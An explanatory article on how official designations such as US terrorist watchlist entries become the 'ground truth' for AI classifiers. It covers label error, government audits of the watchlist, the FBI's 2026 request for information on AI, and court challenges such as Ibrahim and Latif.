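# Auditing and contesting the labels behind high-stakes AI classifiers

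## When an official designation becomes a classifier's correct answer

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, borrowers into likely or unlikely to repay, and travellers into risky or not. Banks, hospitals, police forces, border agencies and armies use them. Developers build most classifiers by supervised learning. They collect past cases, label each with the answer they regard as correct, and use an algorithm to find which features of a case go with which answer. In security, policing and immigration, the label is often an official decision about a person, such as an entry on a terrorist watchlist or in a gang database. Outsiders usually cannot check the entry, and the person it names may never see it.

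### How labels train and score a classifier

The answer attached to an example is its *label*. A bank that wants to predict defaults might take 50,000 old loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and payment history, and label each one "repaid" or "unpaid". In the most common methods, training starts from a formula with arbitrary numerical weights. The algorithm runs the formula on the loans, measures how far the outputs differ from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. The developer keeps some of the loans out of training and runs the finished classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy is the share of these loans for which its output matches the label.

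Labels therefore serve as both the target in training and the answer key in testing, and practitioners call them *ground truth* in both roles. An introductory page from IBM describes ground truth as the "gold standard" of accurate data and the "correct answer" for checking a model's output. People in the field use the phrase this way, but labels become ground truth when a developer treats them as correct, whether or not they are.

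Mistakes in the label do more damage than mistakes elsewhere in the data. If the income figures in the loan file are unreliable, training will tend to give income less weight, because it predicts the label poorly. Training doesn't correct the label in this way, because it weights the other variables by how well they predict that label. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* says that bias in the definition of the target is guaranteed to carry over into the predictions, and gives the examples of using arrests to measure crime and managers' reviews to measure how good an employee is.

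Accuracy is only one of several scores. The usual definitions, as Google gives them in its guide for developers, start from a count of right and wrong answers:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who really have the trait.
- *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags.
- A *false positive* is a person flagged who does not have the trait, and the false positive rate is the share of all people without the trait whom the classifier flags.

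How these relate depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the trait. When 1% of cases are positive, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate but useless, according to Google's guide. Low base rates also sharply lower precision. If one person in 10,000 has a trait, a classifier might catch 99% of those people and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag 99 correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so its precision would be just under 1%.

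All of these definitions refer to people who *really* have the trait. A tester with a loan file can look up who failed to pay. But a watchlist doesn't record who is actually a threat, so a tester using one substitutes "is on the list" for "is a threat" in the formulas and still calls the results precision and recall.

### Observed events and official judgements

"Suspected terrorist" is a *designation*, a label that an official assigns to a person after weighing information that may be incomplete or disputed. An unpaid loan, by contrast, is an event recorded in the bank's ledger, and two clerks reading the ledger would give it the same label.

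Labels that record events have weaknesses too. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome a decision-maker cares about from the proxy recorded in the data. For example, default stands in for creditworthiness, and re-arrest for recidivism. Past decisions also determine which events can be observed. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies the same problem in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where nobody can observe whether a patient would have recovered once doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Biomedical researchers often deal with this by assuming that the past decision was right and filling in the label to match. When the label is an official designation, they have no choice of remedy, because the past decision is already the label for everyone in the data.

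US agencies make most watchlist entries on *reasonable suspicion*, a standard that requires facts an official can articulate but far less than proof. The standard comes from the law on police stops, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). In 1995 a man holding an opaque bag ran when he saw police cars arriving in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. Officers caught him, patted him down and found a handgun. The Court upheld the stop, holding that reasonable suspicion takes more than a hunch but "considerably less than preponderance of the evidence". It acknowledged that the rule "accepts the risk that officers may stop innocent people", so an officer's suspicion can meet the standard even when the person has done nothing wrong.

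The Court's answer to that risk was that a street stop is brief and the officer must let the person go if he learns nothing more. A label in a training file has no similar safeguard. The file records a 1 or a 0 without the standard of proof behind the 1, so training treats "an official had grounds to suspect this man" exactly as it would treat "this man is a terrorist".

*Wardlow* also shows how much such labels can depend on who assigns them. All nine justices declined to adopt a fixed rule about people who run from the police. On whether this officer's evidence amounted to reasonable suspicion they split five to four, with the same record in front of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to describe disagreement of this kind. They borrow the measurement-error model of survey research and treat an observed label as a sum:

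label = true answer + difficulty of the case + lasting tendencies of the labeller + passing circumstances

An unclear file produces the first kind of error, a habitually suspicious analyst the second, and a tired analyst the third. To estimate these errors separately, a researcher needs labels from several people for the same cases, which an agency can't provide if it stores only one outcome per person. Chew and colleagues tested the model on a language dataset that had several people's labels for each case.

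Predicting official suspicion can be a legitimate task, provided everyone reads the output as a forecast of suspicion. If analysts have more files than they have time to read, a program that finds the ones they would probably regard as suspicious may well be useful. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to an output variable that somebody chose. An agency therefore should not report a score for predicting suspicion as a score for finding terrorists, or use the output to justify an action that requires more than suspicion.

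### Five ways a designation can fail

A shared name or a mistyped birth date may attach a label to the wrong person, even though the information behind it is true of someone else.

The facts may be wrong. Here the record does concern the right person, but an informant lied, or an officer misread what he saw.

A designation can also go out of date. A man who belonged to a gang at seventeen may have left it at twenty, and if the label has no date, nobody using his file when he is thirty can tell that it no longer applies.

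The category may also be too loose, so that some people fit its definition but lack the trait that matters. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this mismatch between what the label means and what the user wants to know a construct gap, and separates it from measurement error. The category used for the US terrorist watchlist widened in 2025, when the Trump administration designated Mexican cartels and gangs such as MS-13 as terrorist organisations. The FBI, which maintains the list, told The Washington Times (2025) in June that the order behind the designations had allowed it to add their members. Border officers averaged 360 watchlist detections a year during President Trump's first term. In September 2025 alone they recorded 957, including 922 at legal crossings from Mexico, The Washington Times (2025) reported in November. The Washington Examiner's *US on track to intercept 16 times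 as many suspected terrorists* projected more than 12,000 for 2026.

Rodney Scott, who heads US Customs and Border Protection, said that the rise was "not a surge in new threats" and credited better identification of dangerous people who had always been there. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, suspected that the count included people with "a very attenuated connection to a cartel", perhaps a relative in one or a family that had paid one under pressure. Readers cannot tell from the published totals which of them is right. On either view, the meaning of a watchlist match changed, so a classifier built on matches from 2024 would score differently against those of late 2025 even if no traveller had changed his behaviour.

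Finally, real cases may be missing from the list. Training usually treats everyone without a label as a negative example, so each unlisted threat is used as an example of a harmless person. An auditor can investigate the other four failures by examining individual entries, but missing cases have no entries.

### A list of 1,000 names in a population of 1,000,000

Suppose a population of 1,000,000 people contains 100 real threats, a base rate of one in 10,000. An agency keeps a list of 1,000 people, of whom 70 are real threats and 930 pose no threat. The other 30 real threats are not on the list.

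Of three classifiers, the first, the copier, reproduces the list exactly. The second, the perfect detector, flags the 100 real threats and nobody else. The third is worthless because it flags 100 harmless people, 70 of whom are on the list.

| Classifier | People flagged | Real threats among them | Precision and recall against the list | Precision and recall against reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
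| Copier | 1,000 | 70 | 100% and 100% | 7% and 70% |
| Perfect detector | 100 | 100 | 70% and 7% | 100% and 100% |
| Worthless | 100 | 0 | 70% and 7% | 0% and 0% |

The copier scores perfectly against the list, though 93 of every 100 people it flags are harmless. The perfect detector flags 100 people, of whom 70 are on the list, so its precision is 70% and it finds only 7% of the list's 1,000 names. A developer choosing between the two on these scores would reject the perfect detector. The worthless classifier gets the same scores as the perfect detector, even though everyone it flags is harmless.

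Plain accuracy, measured against the list, barely distinguishes the perfect detector from a program that flags nobody. The detector disagrees with the list on 960 people in a million and scores 99.904%, while the program disagrees on 1,000 and scores 99.900%.

The numbers are invented, and a real list could be far better. If the agency's list had 100 names and 95 of them were real threats, the copier would have 95% precision and 95% recall against reality, and few people would object to using the list as an answer key. But the copier would score 100% against the list, just as it did when 93% of the names were harmless. So accuracy against the list cannot distinguish a classifier that finds threats from one that repeats the agency's mistakes, and a larger test set drawn from the same list would only measure the agreement more precisely. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* makes the general point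 that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the bias is a gap between the data and something outside them. Public datasets can’t be assumed correct either. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found about one label in ten wrong in a public benchmark on which the best model's reported accuracy is 98.8%.

Distinguishing the classifiers would require *independent evidence*, meaning evidence about the trait that neither the labelling process nor the classifier produced. How much of it exists varies by trait. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that someone could measure but for practical reasons has not. Whether a person would one day carry out an attack is unobservable, while citizenship can mostly be established from documents.

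### Tracing and answering a label

Even without independent evidence, an overseer can ask where a label came from. *Label provenance* is the record of who assigned a label, when, by what standard and on what evidence. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) shows how a full record helps, using venture-financing documents, where the stakes are far lower. Every label in its benchmark comes with a supporting quotation and the public filing that contains it. When the benchmark's makers checked the quotations, they removed 36 of 470 items, most because the quotation did not appear in the window of text supplied with the question. A label with good provenance can still be wrong. One annotator produced every label and also decided to remove seven more items, so nobody independent had reviewed the judgements.

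A labelled person often has evidence that no file contains, such as that he has a namesake or left the gang years ago. *Contestability* is that person's ability to learn of the label, see the reasons, answer them and have an error corrected. *Redress* is the procedure for asking an agency to review a designation, and what follows from that review. Without them, an error can persist and also spread through a *feedback loop*, in which decisions based on labels produce the data used to make later labels. The FBI told The Washington Times that the watchlist's broad reach "results in higher reporting of terrorism-related encounters". If officials then treated those encounters as grounds for further entries, listing some people would produce the evidence for listing more.

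An overseer deciding whether to trust a classifier built on official designations can ask the agency what evidence, apart from the designations themselves, shows that the people the classifier flags have the trait it is supposed to detect. The overseer can also ask how a person flagged in error would find out and get the record corrected. The agency might offer source records, a sample that outsiders have checked, or decisions that a court has reviewed. It might also have nothing to offer except the classifier's score against the agency's own list.

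## The US terrorist watchlist and what its auditors found

The US government's terrorist watchlist, formally the Terrorist Screening Dataset, is its central list of people it knows or suspects to be terrorists. In September 2003 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to combine the dozen or more separate lists they had been using, and the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, opened that December. The FBI renamed it the Threat Screening Center in March 2025. Repeated government audits show how an official's suspicion becomes an entry and how entries go wrong.

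### From an agent's form to a border officer's screen

FBI policy required agents to nominate every subject of an international terrorism investigation for the watchlist within ten working days of opening the case, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The rule applied even to preliminary investigations, which are meant to find out whether the subject has links to a terrorist group. In domestic cases, agents had to nominate the subjects of full investigations, but field offices could decide whether to nominate the subjects of preliminary ones.

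A unit at FBI headquarters checked the agent's form for errors and sent it to the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools US intelligence on international terrorism. Analysts there reviewed the nomination and entered the man in a classified database called TIDE. Every weeknight TIDE exported its new entries to the screening centre. Staff there made the last check, and a nightly export sent the accepted record to the systems that border officers, visa officials, airport screeners and police consult. Domestic nominations went straight from FBI headquarters to the screening centre, because TIDE may not hold purely domestic terrorism information. To correct a record or remove a name, the agent filed the same form again, and it followed the same route.

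In *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a nomination process that is still much the same. Both the FBI and intelligence agencies nominate people, and the screening centre makes the final decision on every nomination.

The reasons for suspecting a person, which officials call derogatory information, stay in TIDE or in the FBI's case file. The watchlist is a sensitive but unclassified dataset of names, birth dates, fingerprints, photographs and similar details. A border officer therefore sees the designation without the evidence for it, and so would a developer who trained a classifier on the list.

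When a traveller's details resemble a record, the officer calls the centre, which decides whether the traveller is the person in the record. The centre logged more than 99,000 such encounters between December 2003 and May 2007. It confirmed a match in 53.4% of them, ruled one out in 43.4%, and could not tell in the rest. A confirmed match establishes only who the traveller is, and the record may still be wrong about him.

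The centre rejected about 1% of the 468,749 nominations that agencies made in fiscal year 2013, according to figures the government disclosed in *Mohamed v. Holder*, a lawsuit over the No Fly List. The low rate could mean that the centre's review stops few weak nominations, or that few weak nominations reach it. The 2009 audit offers some support for the second explanation, because an official at the FBI headquarters unit estimated that 70% of field offices' first submissions contained errors. But the unit could not always document the problem, and an error on a form does not necessarily mean that the case against the person is weak.

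### Standards, sub-lists and consequences

Every entry needs enough identifying detail for a screener to recognise the person. Most also need reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged in terrorism, has been or intends to be, or has prepared or aided it. The centre then assigns the entry to a sub-list. GAO sets out the criteria and gives examples of what can happen to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents:

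| Sub-list | What an entry requires | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of a violent terrorist act that the person is capable of | No flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Enhanced airport screening, and perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
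| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Possibly the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists (the default) | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, possible refusal of citizenship or of entry to the country |
| Watchlist exceptions | A connection to a known or suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion of the person | Loss of expedited airport screening, and closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

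Agencies also consult the list when they decide on passports, visas, security clearances, transport workers' credentials and gun purchases. Police officers who stop a listed driver receive a message to approach with caution and call the centre. They must not tell the driver that he may be on the list, because the government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is listed. Officials argue that disclosure could reveal sources and methods, and prompt a suspect to destroy evidence or change his behaviour. The secrecy also means that a person who could prove a mistake usually has no occasion to do so.

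The dataset includes the people in the last row of the table although no agency has reasonable suspicion that they are terrorists. A developer who used the whole dataset as ground truth and marked every entry as a positive example would train a classifier to treat a suspect's acquaintance the same as a suspected bomber.

Critics also object to how little the main standard excludes. The FBI says nobody can go on the list solely because of race, ethnicity, religion or activity that the First Amendment protects. *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, a Just Security article by Brennan Center writers, calls this safeguard meaningless because a nomination could rest almost entirely on someone's religion as long as the nominator added one other factor. The article also points out that a nominator can meet the standard while thinking the person probably does not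 fit the criteria, which follows from the definition of reasonable suspicion.

### Audits of 2007 and 2008

The screening centre accepted all 18 recommendations in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007). For that audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General took 105 records that had already passed through the centre's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. In 35 records the identifying details differed between the watchlist and the databases that feed it or draw on it. Seven records had not reached every screening system that should have received them. Five carried the wrong handling instructions, which tell an officer how to treat the person. (These add up to more than 38% because some records had more than one fault.)

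The 38% figure measures clerical reliability, not whether the people on the watchlist belonged there. A mismatched birth date can still get a namesake detained or let a suspect through. The auditors also found 2,533 sets of duplicate records. In one pair, one record described a man as armed and dangerous and noted a warrant for his arrest, while the other mentioned neither.

The centre's own review came closer to testing who belonged on the list. In July 2006 a committee of the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, issued guidance on how to apply the No Fly criteria correctly. The centre's staff reviewed all 71,872 records then on the No Fly List and concluded in January 2007 that it should have 34,230. They recommended moving 22,412 records to the milder Selectee List and decided that another 5,086 people belonged on neither list. The Inspector General's auditors checked 15 of the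 reviewed records and found no inaccuracies.

The review shows that careful rereading works, and that a list can depart far from its own criteria before anyone rereads it. Routine checks were less thorough. The auditors saw some analysts read every document supporting a record while others relied on a summary. New analysts had a few days' training. The database had grown from 150,000 records in April 2004 to 724,442 in April 2007. Officials said they had reviewed over 670,000 records in less than a year and would soon finish the whole list. The auditors doubted this, partly because the centre's tally could count the same record several times.

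People's complaints about their treatment led to a closer review of individual watchlist records, and 45% of the records involved needed to be changed or deleted. That rate can't be applied to the whole list because it covers only people who had problems and complained.

For the next audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008), auditors interviewed more than 100 officials and learned that the National Counterterrorism Center had been treating FBI intelligence reports as nominations. The FBI circulated these reports to share information, not to request listings. The centre created watchlist records from them and named the FBI as the source. The FBI did not know this, so it never updated the records or asked for their removal. The same thing had happened to the Drug Enforcement Administration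 and to the US office that deals with Interpol. Anyone who traced such a record to its stated source would have reached an agency that had never decided that the person was a suspected terrorist.

### What the "35 percent" of 2009 measured

When the 2009 audit came out, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, announced it under the title *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. In the press release, the group wrote slightly more cautiously that the list "may contain" such an error rate. Caroline Fredrickson, who ran its Washington legislative office, said the audit strongly suggested that the government was wrongly identifying "hundreds of thousands of people" as terrorists.

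In February 2008 the screening centre gave the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General a list of 68,669 identities that the watchlist attributed to the FBI. An identity is a record of one name or alias, and the average listed person had just over two. For 35% of these identities, or nearly 24,000, the attached FBI case code was out of date or unrelated to terrorism. This was a reason to look further but did not prove that the listings were wrong, because an active terrorism case could have been filed under an obsolete code.

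The auditors found 261 such identities, belonging to 101 people, at field offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis, and compared each person's record with the case file. The FBI was still investigating 39 of the people or could otherwise justify keeping them on the list. For 59 others, it had closed the case or could give no justification, and it removed them. The other three cases involved a disputed removal, a bad data import and a man whom the FBI had removed on time. The 59 had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed, and two of them were dead. Screeners had encountered ten of the 59 a total of 49 times after they should have been removed.

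The auditors also examined 39 records from FBI headquarters that had codes for matters such as fingerprints or administration. For 31 of them, the case had closed or the FBI could not determine why it had listed the person. The other eight people were under investigation, and their records needed only a corrected code.

In the field office sample, 58% of the people whose records had suspicious codes were wrongly listed, well above 35%. If that rate held for all of the nearly 24,000 identities with such codes, about 14,000, or a fifth of the FBI's total, should have been removed. But the three offices the auditors chose may not represent the rest, and records with current codes also had errors.

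The ACLU wasn't justified in applying the 35% error rate to the whole list. The 68,669 identities were about 6% of the 1.1 million on the watchlist at the end of 2008, and other agencies' records could have been better or worse. The 1.1 million were also identities rather than people. The screening centre estimated that they belonged to about 400,000 people, so a 35% error rate would have meant 140,000 people.

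The press release's account of how names got on the list without an investigation was better supported. An FBI official estimated that the bureau had nominated about 50,000 people whom US forces had detained in Afghanistan and Iraq, after collecting their fingerprints. The FBI did not review these nominations. It saw its role as passing on judgements the Defense Department had made by its own criteria, and officials at the counterterrorism centre worried about how little information came with them. The bureau's hostage rescue team also collected fingerprints overseas, and its members did not know that this put people on the watchlist. FBI offices abroad forwarded over 1,700 more from foreign governments, in some cases with little or no independent analysis of whether the person was a potential terrorist. The unit that submitted these entries, which were based on fingerprints and the word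 of people outside the FBI, had no formal process for removing them.

### People who qualified but were not on the list

The 2009 auditors also found omissions. In 32 (15%) of the 216 terrorism investigations they sampled at the three field offices, agents had failed to nominate a total of 35 subjects whom they should have nominated. Some agents did not know that the rule covered domestic cases, and one said he had forgotten the paperwork. In at least three cases, someone with the same name as an unlisted subject entered the United States while the subject was unlisted.

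Late nominations were even more common. The FBI missed its own deadlines in 74 of 95 investigations, and those nominations took 42 days on average. It was also late to remove the subject in 61 of 85 closed cases, taking 60 days on average, and in another seven the subject was still on the list, against FBI policy.

JURIST's *FBI failing to maintain accurate terrorist watchlist* (2009) reported that the FBI said after the audit that it remained committed to balancing national security with accurate and efficient watchlisting. The FBI seems to have succeeded in avoiding omissions. Courthouse News reported that the Inspector General's follow-up audit identified no subjects whom the FBI had failed to nominate, but still criticised delays at headquarters.

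Auditors could find these omissions only because they could compare the watchlist with the FBI's investigation files. This method can count suspects whom the FBI investigated but failed to list, but it can't find a plotter whom no agency has noticed, because he appears in neither record.

### What counted as an error

The error rate in each audit depended on what the auditors compared the records with. They used other databases in 2007, and mostly the state of the FBI's case and the FBI's own policy in 2009. The No Fly review applied the most demanding of these tests by comparing records with the criteria for listing, but it checked only whether the information in the file met those criteria.

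If an informant with a grudge invented the Miami man's links abroad, and the agent has not yet found this out, the man's listing would still pass all the audits. His birth date is right, his record has reached every system, the case is open and the informant's story amounts to reasonable suspicion. If another man really is planning an attack, but the FBI fails to find evidence and closes its preliminary investigation, an auditor will count his continued listing as an error.

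The auditors were right to count this way. They were checking whether agencies followed the rules, and an agency breaks the rules when it keeps people on a watchlist after dropping its suspicions of them. But a developer can't infer from a clean audit what share of listed people are threats. Reasonable suspicion is such a low standard that most people on a list could be harmless even if agencies followed every rule.

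To measure that share, somebody would need independent evidence of what a sample of listed people were really doing, which would be very hard to get for most people on the watchlist. The great majority are foreigners, and many are beyond the reach of US investigators. Attacks are rare, so years without one do not clear anybody, and a person kept off aircraft by the No Fly List might have been dangerous on board. Convictions would settle a few cases, but the FBI would mostly have picked those people for investigation by the same process that put them on the list.

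### The case for the list, and its condition in 2025

Officials have usually defended the watchlist by citing what it prevents. After the 2007 audit, Leonard Boyle, then director of the screening centre, told The Washington Times (2007) that the auditors had failed to mention the many terrorists the list had kept out of the country. He also called the list a "force multiplier of 750,000 police officers", since any of them could now learn at a traffic stop that a driver was of interest to the FBI.

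The second argument is good even if most listed people are not terrorists. An investigator can learn from a traffic stop where a suspect is and who is with him. The Inspector General also accepted that the list was important, and treated leaving a suspect off it as at least as serious as wrongly listing a traveller. If missing an attacker does far more harm than a needless search, an agency can reasonably tolerate many false positives on a list that triggers searches. The argument weakens as the consequences of being listed grow, and a ban on flying or a refusal of citizenship is much worse than a search. Boyle's claim about terrorists kept out is harder to assess. If Boyle was counting listed people whom officers turned away, the claim assumes that the list was right about them.

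In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that oversees the government's counterterrorism work, reported that the watchlist had about 1.1 million people on it, about 6,000 of them Americans. The 1.1 million figure from 2008 counted identities rather than people. The list had about 400,000 people on it then.

The Board found that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information" over checking old information that may no longer be accurate, as Just Security's contributors note. It called for periodic reviews with consistent methods and wanted agencies to measure whether two recent additions to the records make them more accurate. One is a new kind of identifying data, which the agencies would not let the Board describe. The other is "mitigating information", presumably evidence that a person is not a threat. Identifying data should help reduce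 mistaken matches, which are still common. About 40% of the people screeners initially flag turn out not to be the person on the watchlist. Mitigating information could do more to improve the accuracy of the label itself, because a file that contains only reasons for suspicion will nearly always seem to justify the label.

Writers at the Brennan Center criticised the Board for not asking for measures of whether the list is useful. They argue that the government has never publicly shown in two decades that it is. Within days of the report, President Trump dismissed the Board's Democratic members, which in effect shut it down.

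GAO found similar gaps in how agencies maintained Americans' records. In March 2025 it made 24 recommendations, including that the counterterrorism centre review its nominations of US persons every year and that the screening centre monitor whether its own biannual reviews of them happen on schedule. The agencies agreed with the recommendations but had carried out only one by August. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the counterterrorism centre already prioritises reviewing US persons' records.

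### The FBI's request for AI

On 27 March 2026 the FBI asked companies how AI could help the screening centre and gave them until 10 April to answer. The document was a request for information, a kind of market survey. *FBI Threat Screening Center AI-Enabled Solutions RFI* (2026), a listing on the procurement site Govly, notes that companies could not win a contract by replying.

The FBI described six capabilities. Five are for finding and presenting information: a knowledge base of the centre's procedures, a search across several databases at once, automated reports with citations, queries in ordinary language, and charts and maps. The other is "Predictive Modeling Using Enhanced Data with Traceable Lineage". The system would measure how closely new data resemble the records the centre already has, and use the result to "predict where additional relevant information may be derived" from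 other linked databases.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that obtained the documents and wrote about them in July 2026, concluded that the centre wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist. The FBI declined its request for comment. Read literally, the passage describes only a system that would predict where to find more information, for instance that a record with no passport number probably has a counterpart in another agency's files. Reason's inference is still plausible, because a program that measures how closely new data resemble existing watchlist records would need few changes to score how closely a new person resembles the people on the list. The watchlist would then be its ground truth. The passage neither requests such scores nor rules them out. A writer at Coin Center, a policy group that works mainly on cryptocurrency, could not tell what the FBI meant either. His article,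 *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*, which followed the Reason story, said that the bureau had not yet gone ahead.

The request also mentions "National Security Presidential Memorandum 7", or NSPM-7, a name that two documents share. The first, which President Trump issued in 2017, covers how agencies should share information about national security threats. The second, from September 2025, concerns domestic terrorism and organised political violence, and lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the ideas it associates with that violence. Both Reason and Coin Center think that the FBI meant the 2017 memorandum, which fits the sentence it appears in, about the centre's support for police and other partners. Coin Center adds that the 2025 memorandum does not mention the watchlist. That memorandum does, however, give orders to the Justice Department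 and to FBI-led task forces, and Reason reports that the centre is helping to carry it out. If agents open more investigations because of the 2025 memorandum, more of the people investigated will reach the watchlist through ordinary nominations, and their records will then feed into any model that relies on existing records.

In data management, "traceable lineage" usually means that a user can follow an item back to the system it came from. That would improve on the record-keeping of 2008, when agencies did not know which watchlist entries were under their names. But for the records that the counterterrorism centre had made from other agencies' intelligence reports, a lineage tool would have correctly identified the Drug Enforcement Administration or the FBI as the source, even though nobody there had designated the person. To discover that, a reviewer would also need to see who made the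 decision, by what standard and on what evidence.

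## Challenging a watchlist entry in the US courts

A lawsuit usually examines a single watchlist entry, while an auditor samples many and reads the file behind each. But the plaintiff's lawyers may get to question, under oath, the official who made the entry. In the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, that questioning revealed a mistake the official did not know he had made.

### The form that put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List

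In November 2004, an FBI agent named Kelley nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford University, for the watchlist. The form told agents to tick the lists on which the subject should *not* appear, but Kelley filled it in the opposite way and nominated her for the No Fly List by mistake. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the error in *Rahinah Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), his decision after a five-day trial.

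Kelley interviewed her the next month. He asked about her thesis, her husband, her plans to attend a conference in Hawaii, and about Jemaah Islamiyah, which the United States designates as a terrorist group. A Malaysian professional association has a similar name, but Alsup did not find that Kelley had confused the two.

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her fourteen-year-old daughter. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Around the same time, the screening centre decided she should not have been on the No Fly List, and an official told her that her name had been removed. She flew to Hawaii the next day, with an extra red boarding pass that marked her for additional screening, and then went home to Malaysia.

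On 3 January a State Department official described a stack of pending visa revocations, including Ibrahim's, that were based on entries from an FBI terrorism office and contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official had no time to call each agent to find out why the FBI was investigating these people, and decided to treat the opening of an investigation as a sign in itself that the person might be ineligible for a visa. The department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January and put a warning about her in its visa database. A colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", but guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa.

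The emails connect the revocation to the FBI's investigation, not to the wrongly ticked boxes. Alsup thought Ibrahim could reasonably suspect that the form had caused her visa troubles, but he did not find that it had. He attributed the government's later refusals to give her a visa, in 2009 and 2013, to classified information that had arrived in the meantime. The revocation is still a clear example of a feedback loop, because one agency's decision to investigate her became another agency's evidence against her.

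Alsup was more confident about how the No Fly error could have spread. The screening centre exports its records to separate databases, including ones at the State Department, at Homeland Security, and in Canada and Australia. Correcting the centre's own record does not automatically change the copies it has already sent out. Alsup compared the result to "a bad credit report that will never go away". A classifier's training file would be another such copy. If a developer had taken an extract of the No Fly List in December 2004, it would still have included Ibrahim as a positive example years after the centre removed her.

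In March 2005 she had also filed the official complaint form then used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. A year later the agency replied that if a correction was warranted, it had made one. It did not tell her whether there had been a mistake or whether she was on any list. Redress staff at the screening centre worked from existing records, did no new fieldwork, and did not always contact the agency that had nominated the person.

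Ibrahim sued in January 2006. The government repeatedly asked the courts to dismiss the case, and an appeals court twice revived it. Alsup allowed the government to withhold nearly all the classified documents her lawyers wanted, and he had to clear the courtroom at least ten times during the trial in December 2013. Her elder daughter, a US citizen who was due to testify, missed the trial because a government error kept her off her flight.

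Kelley learned of his mistake at his deposition, eight years after he made it. The screening centre had known since January 2005 that the entry was wrong, but evidently nobody had raised it with him. A clerical audit in December 2004 would not have caught the error, because the nomination form, the watchlist and the No Fly List all matched, and only Kelley could have said that he meant something else.

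By the end of the trial, the government had conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat, had not been one in 2005, and should never have been on the No Fly List. Alsup ordered it to search all its watchlists and related databases for the 2004 designations, and either delete each one or add a correction in the same paragraph as the designation. Officials had to swear to what they had done in each database. This standard is much more demanding than removing a name from the central list, and it could serve as a model for correcting a training set and the classifiers built on it.

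He also ordered the government to tell Ibrahim which part of the immigration statute it had used to refuse her visa. In 2009 a consular officer had written "(Terrorist)" beside the section number on her refusal form. But that section has nine grounds, and one of them covers the spouse or child of someone who is inadmissible for terrorist activity. A list of terrorists compiled from refusals under that section would therefore include some people whose only connection to terrorism was through a relative.

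### Latif and the procedure of 2015

Alsup called Ibrahim's case easy because the government admitted its error and could reveal it without exposing any secret that needed protection. He did not decide whether a person refused boarding has a right to know the information behind a listing that the government still defends.

Another federal court, in Oregon, took up that question later in 2014 in *Latif v. Holder*. The plaintiffs were US citizens and permanent residents who could not fly. Henderson (2026) recounts in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* that, under the system they challenged, a traveller who complained received a letter that announced the review was complete but neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the No Fly List. The court held that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It required the government to give the plaintiffs notice, reasons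 and a chance to answer.

The government introduced a new procedure in 2015. It runs through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, usually called DHS TRIP. A US citizen or permanent resident who has been refused boarding can go through four stages:

| Stage | What officials do | What the traveller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The screening centre checks whether he is the person in the record and, if so, whether he still meets the criteria | Whether he is on the No Fly List |
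| Request for reasons | TSA and the centre prepare an unclassified summary | Which criterion he meets and, where officials think disclosure is safe, some of the supporting information |
| Reply | The centre reads his answer and either removes him or recommends that TSA keep him on the list | That he is off the list, if the centre removes him. The recommendation is not public |
| Final order | The head of TSA keeps him on the list, removes him, or asks the centre for more information | The decision, without any reasons that officials consider too sensitive |

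This gives people on the No Fly List much of what contestability requires. People on the other sub-lists get far less. They can file an inquiry, and the centre may change their records, but the government will not normally tell them whether they were listed.

The reply has sometimes worked. The government told one man that it was concerned about why he had gone to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He sent back a detailed account of what he had done there and came off the list. He could answer because the summary identified the trips in question.

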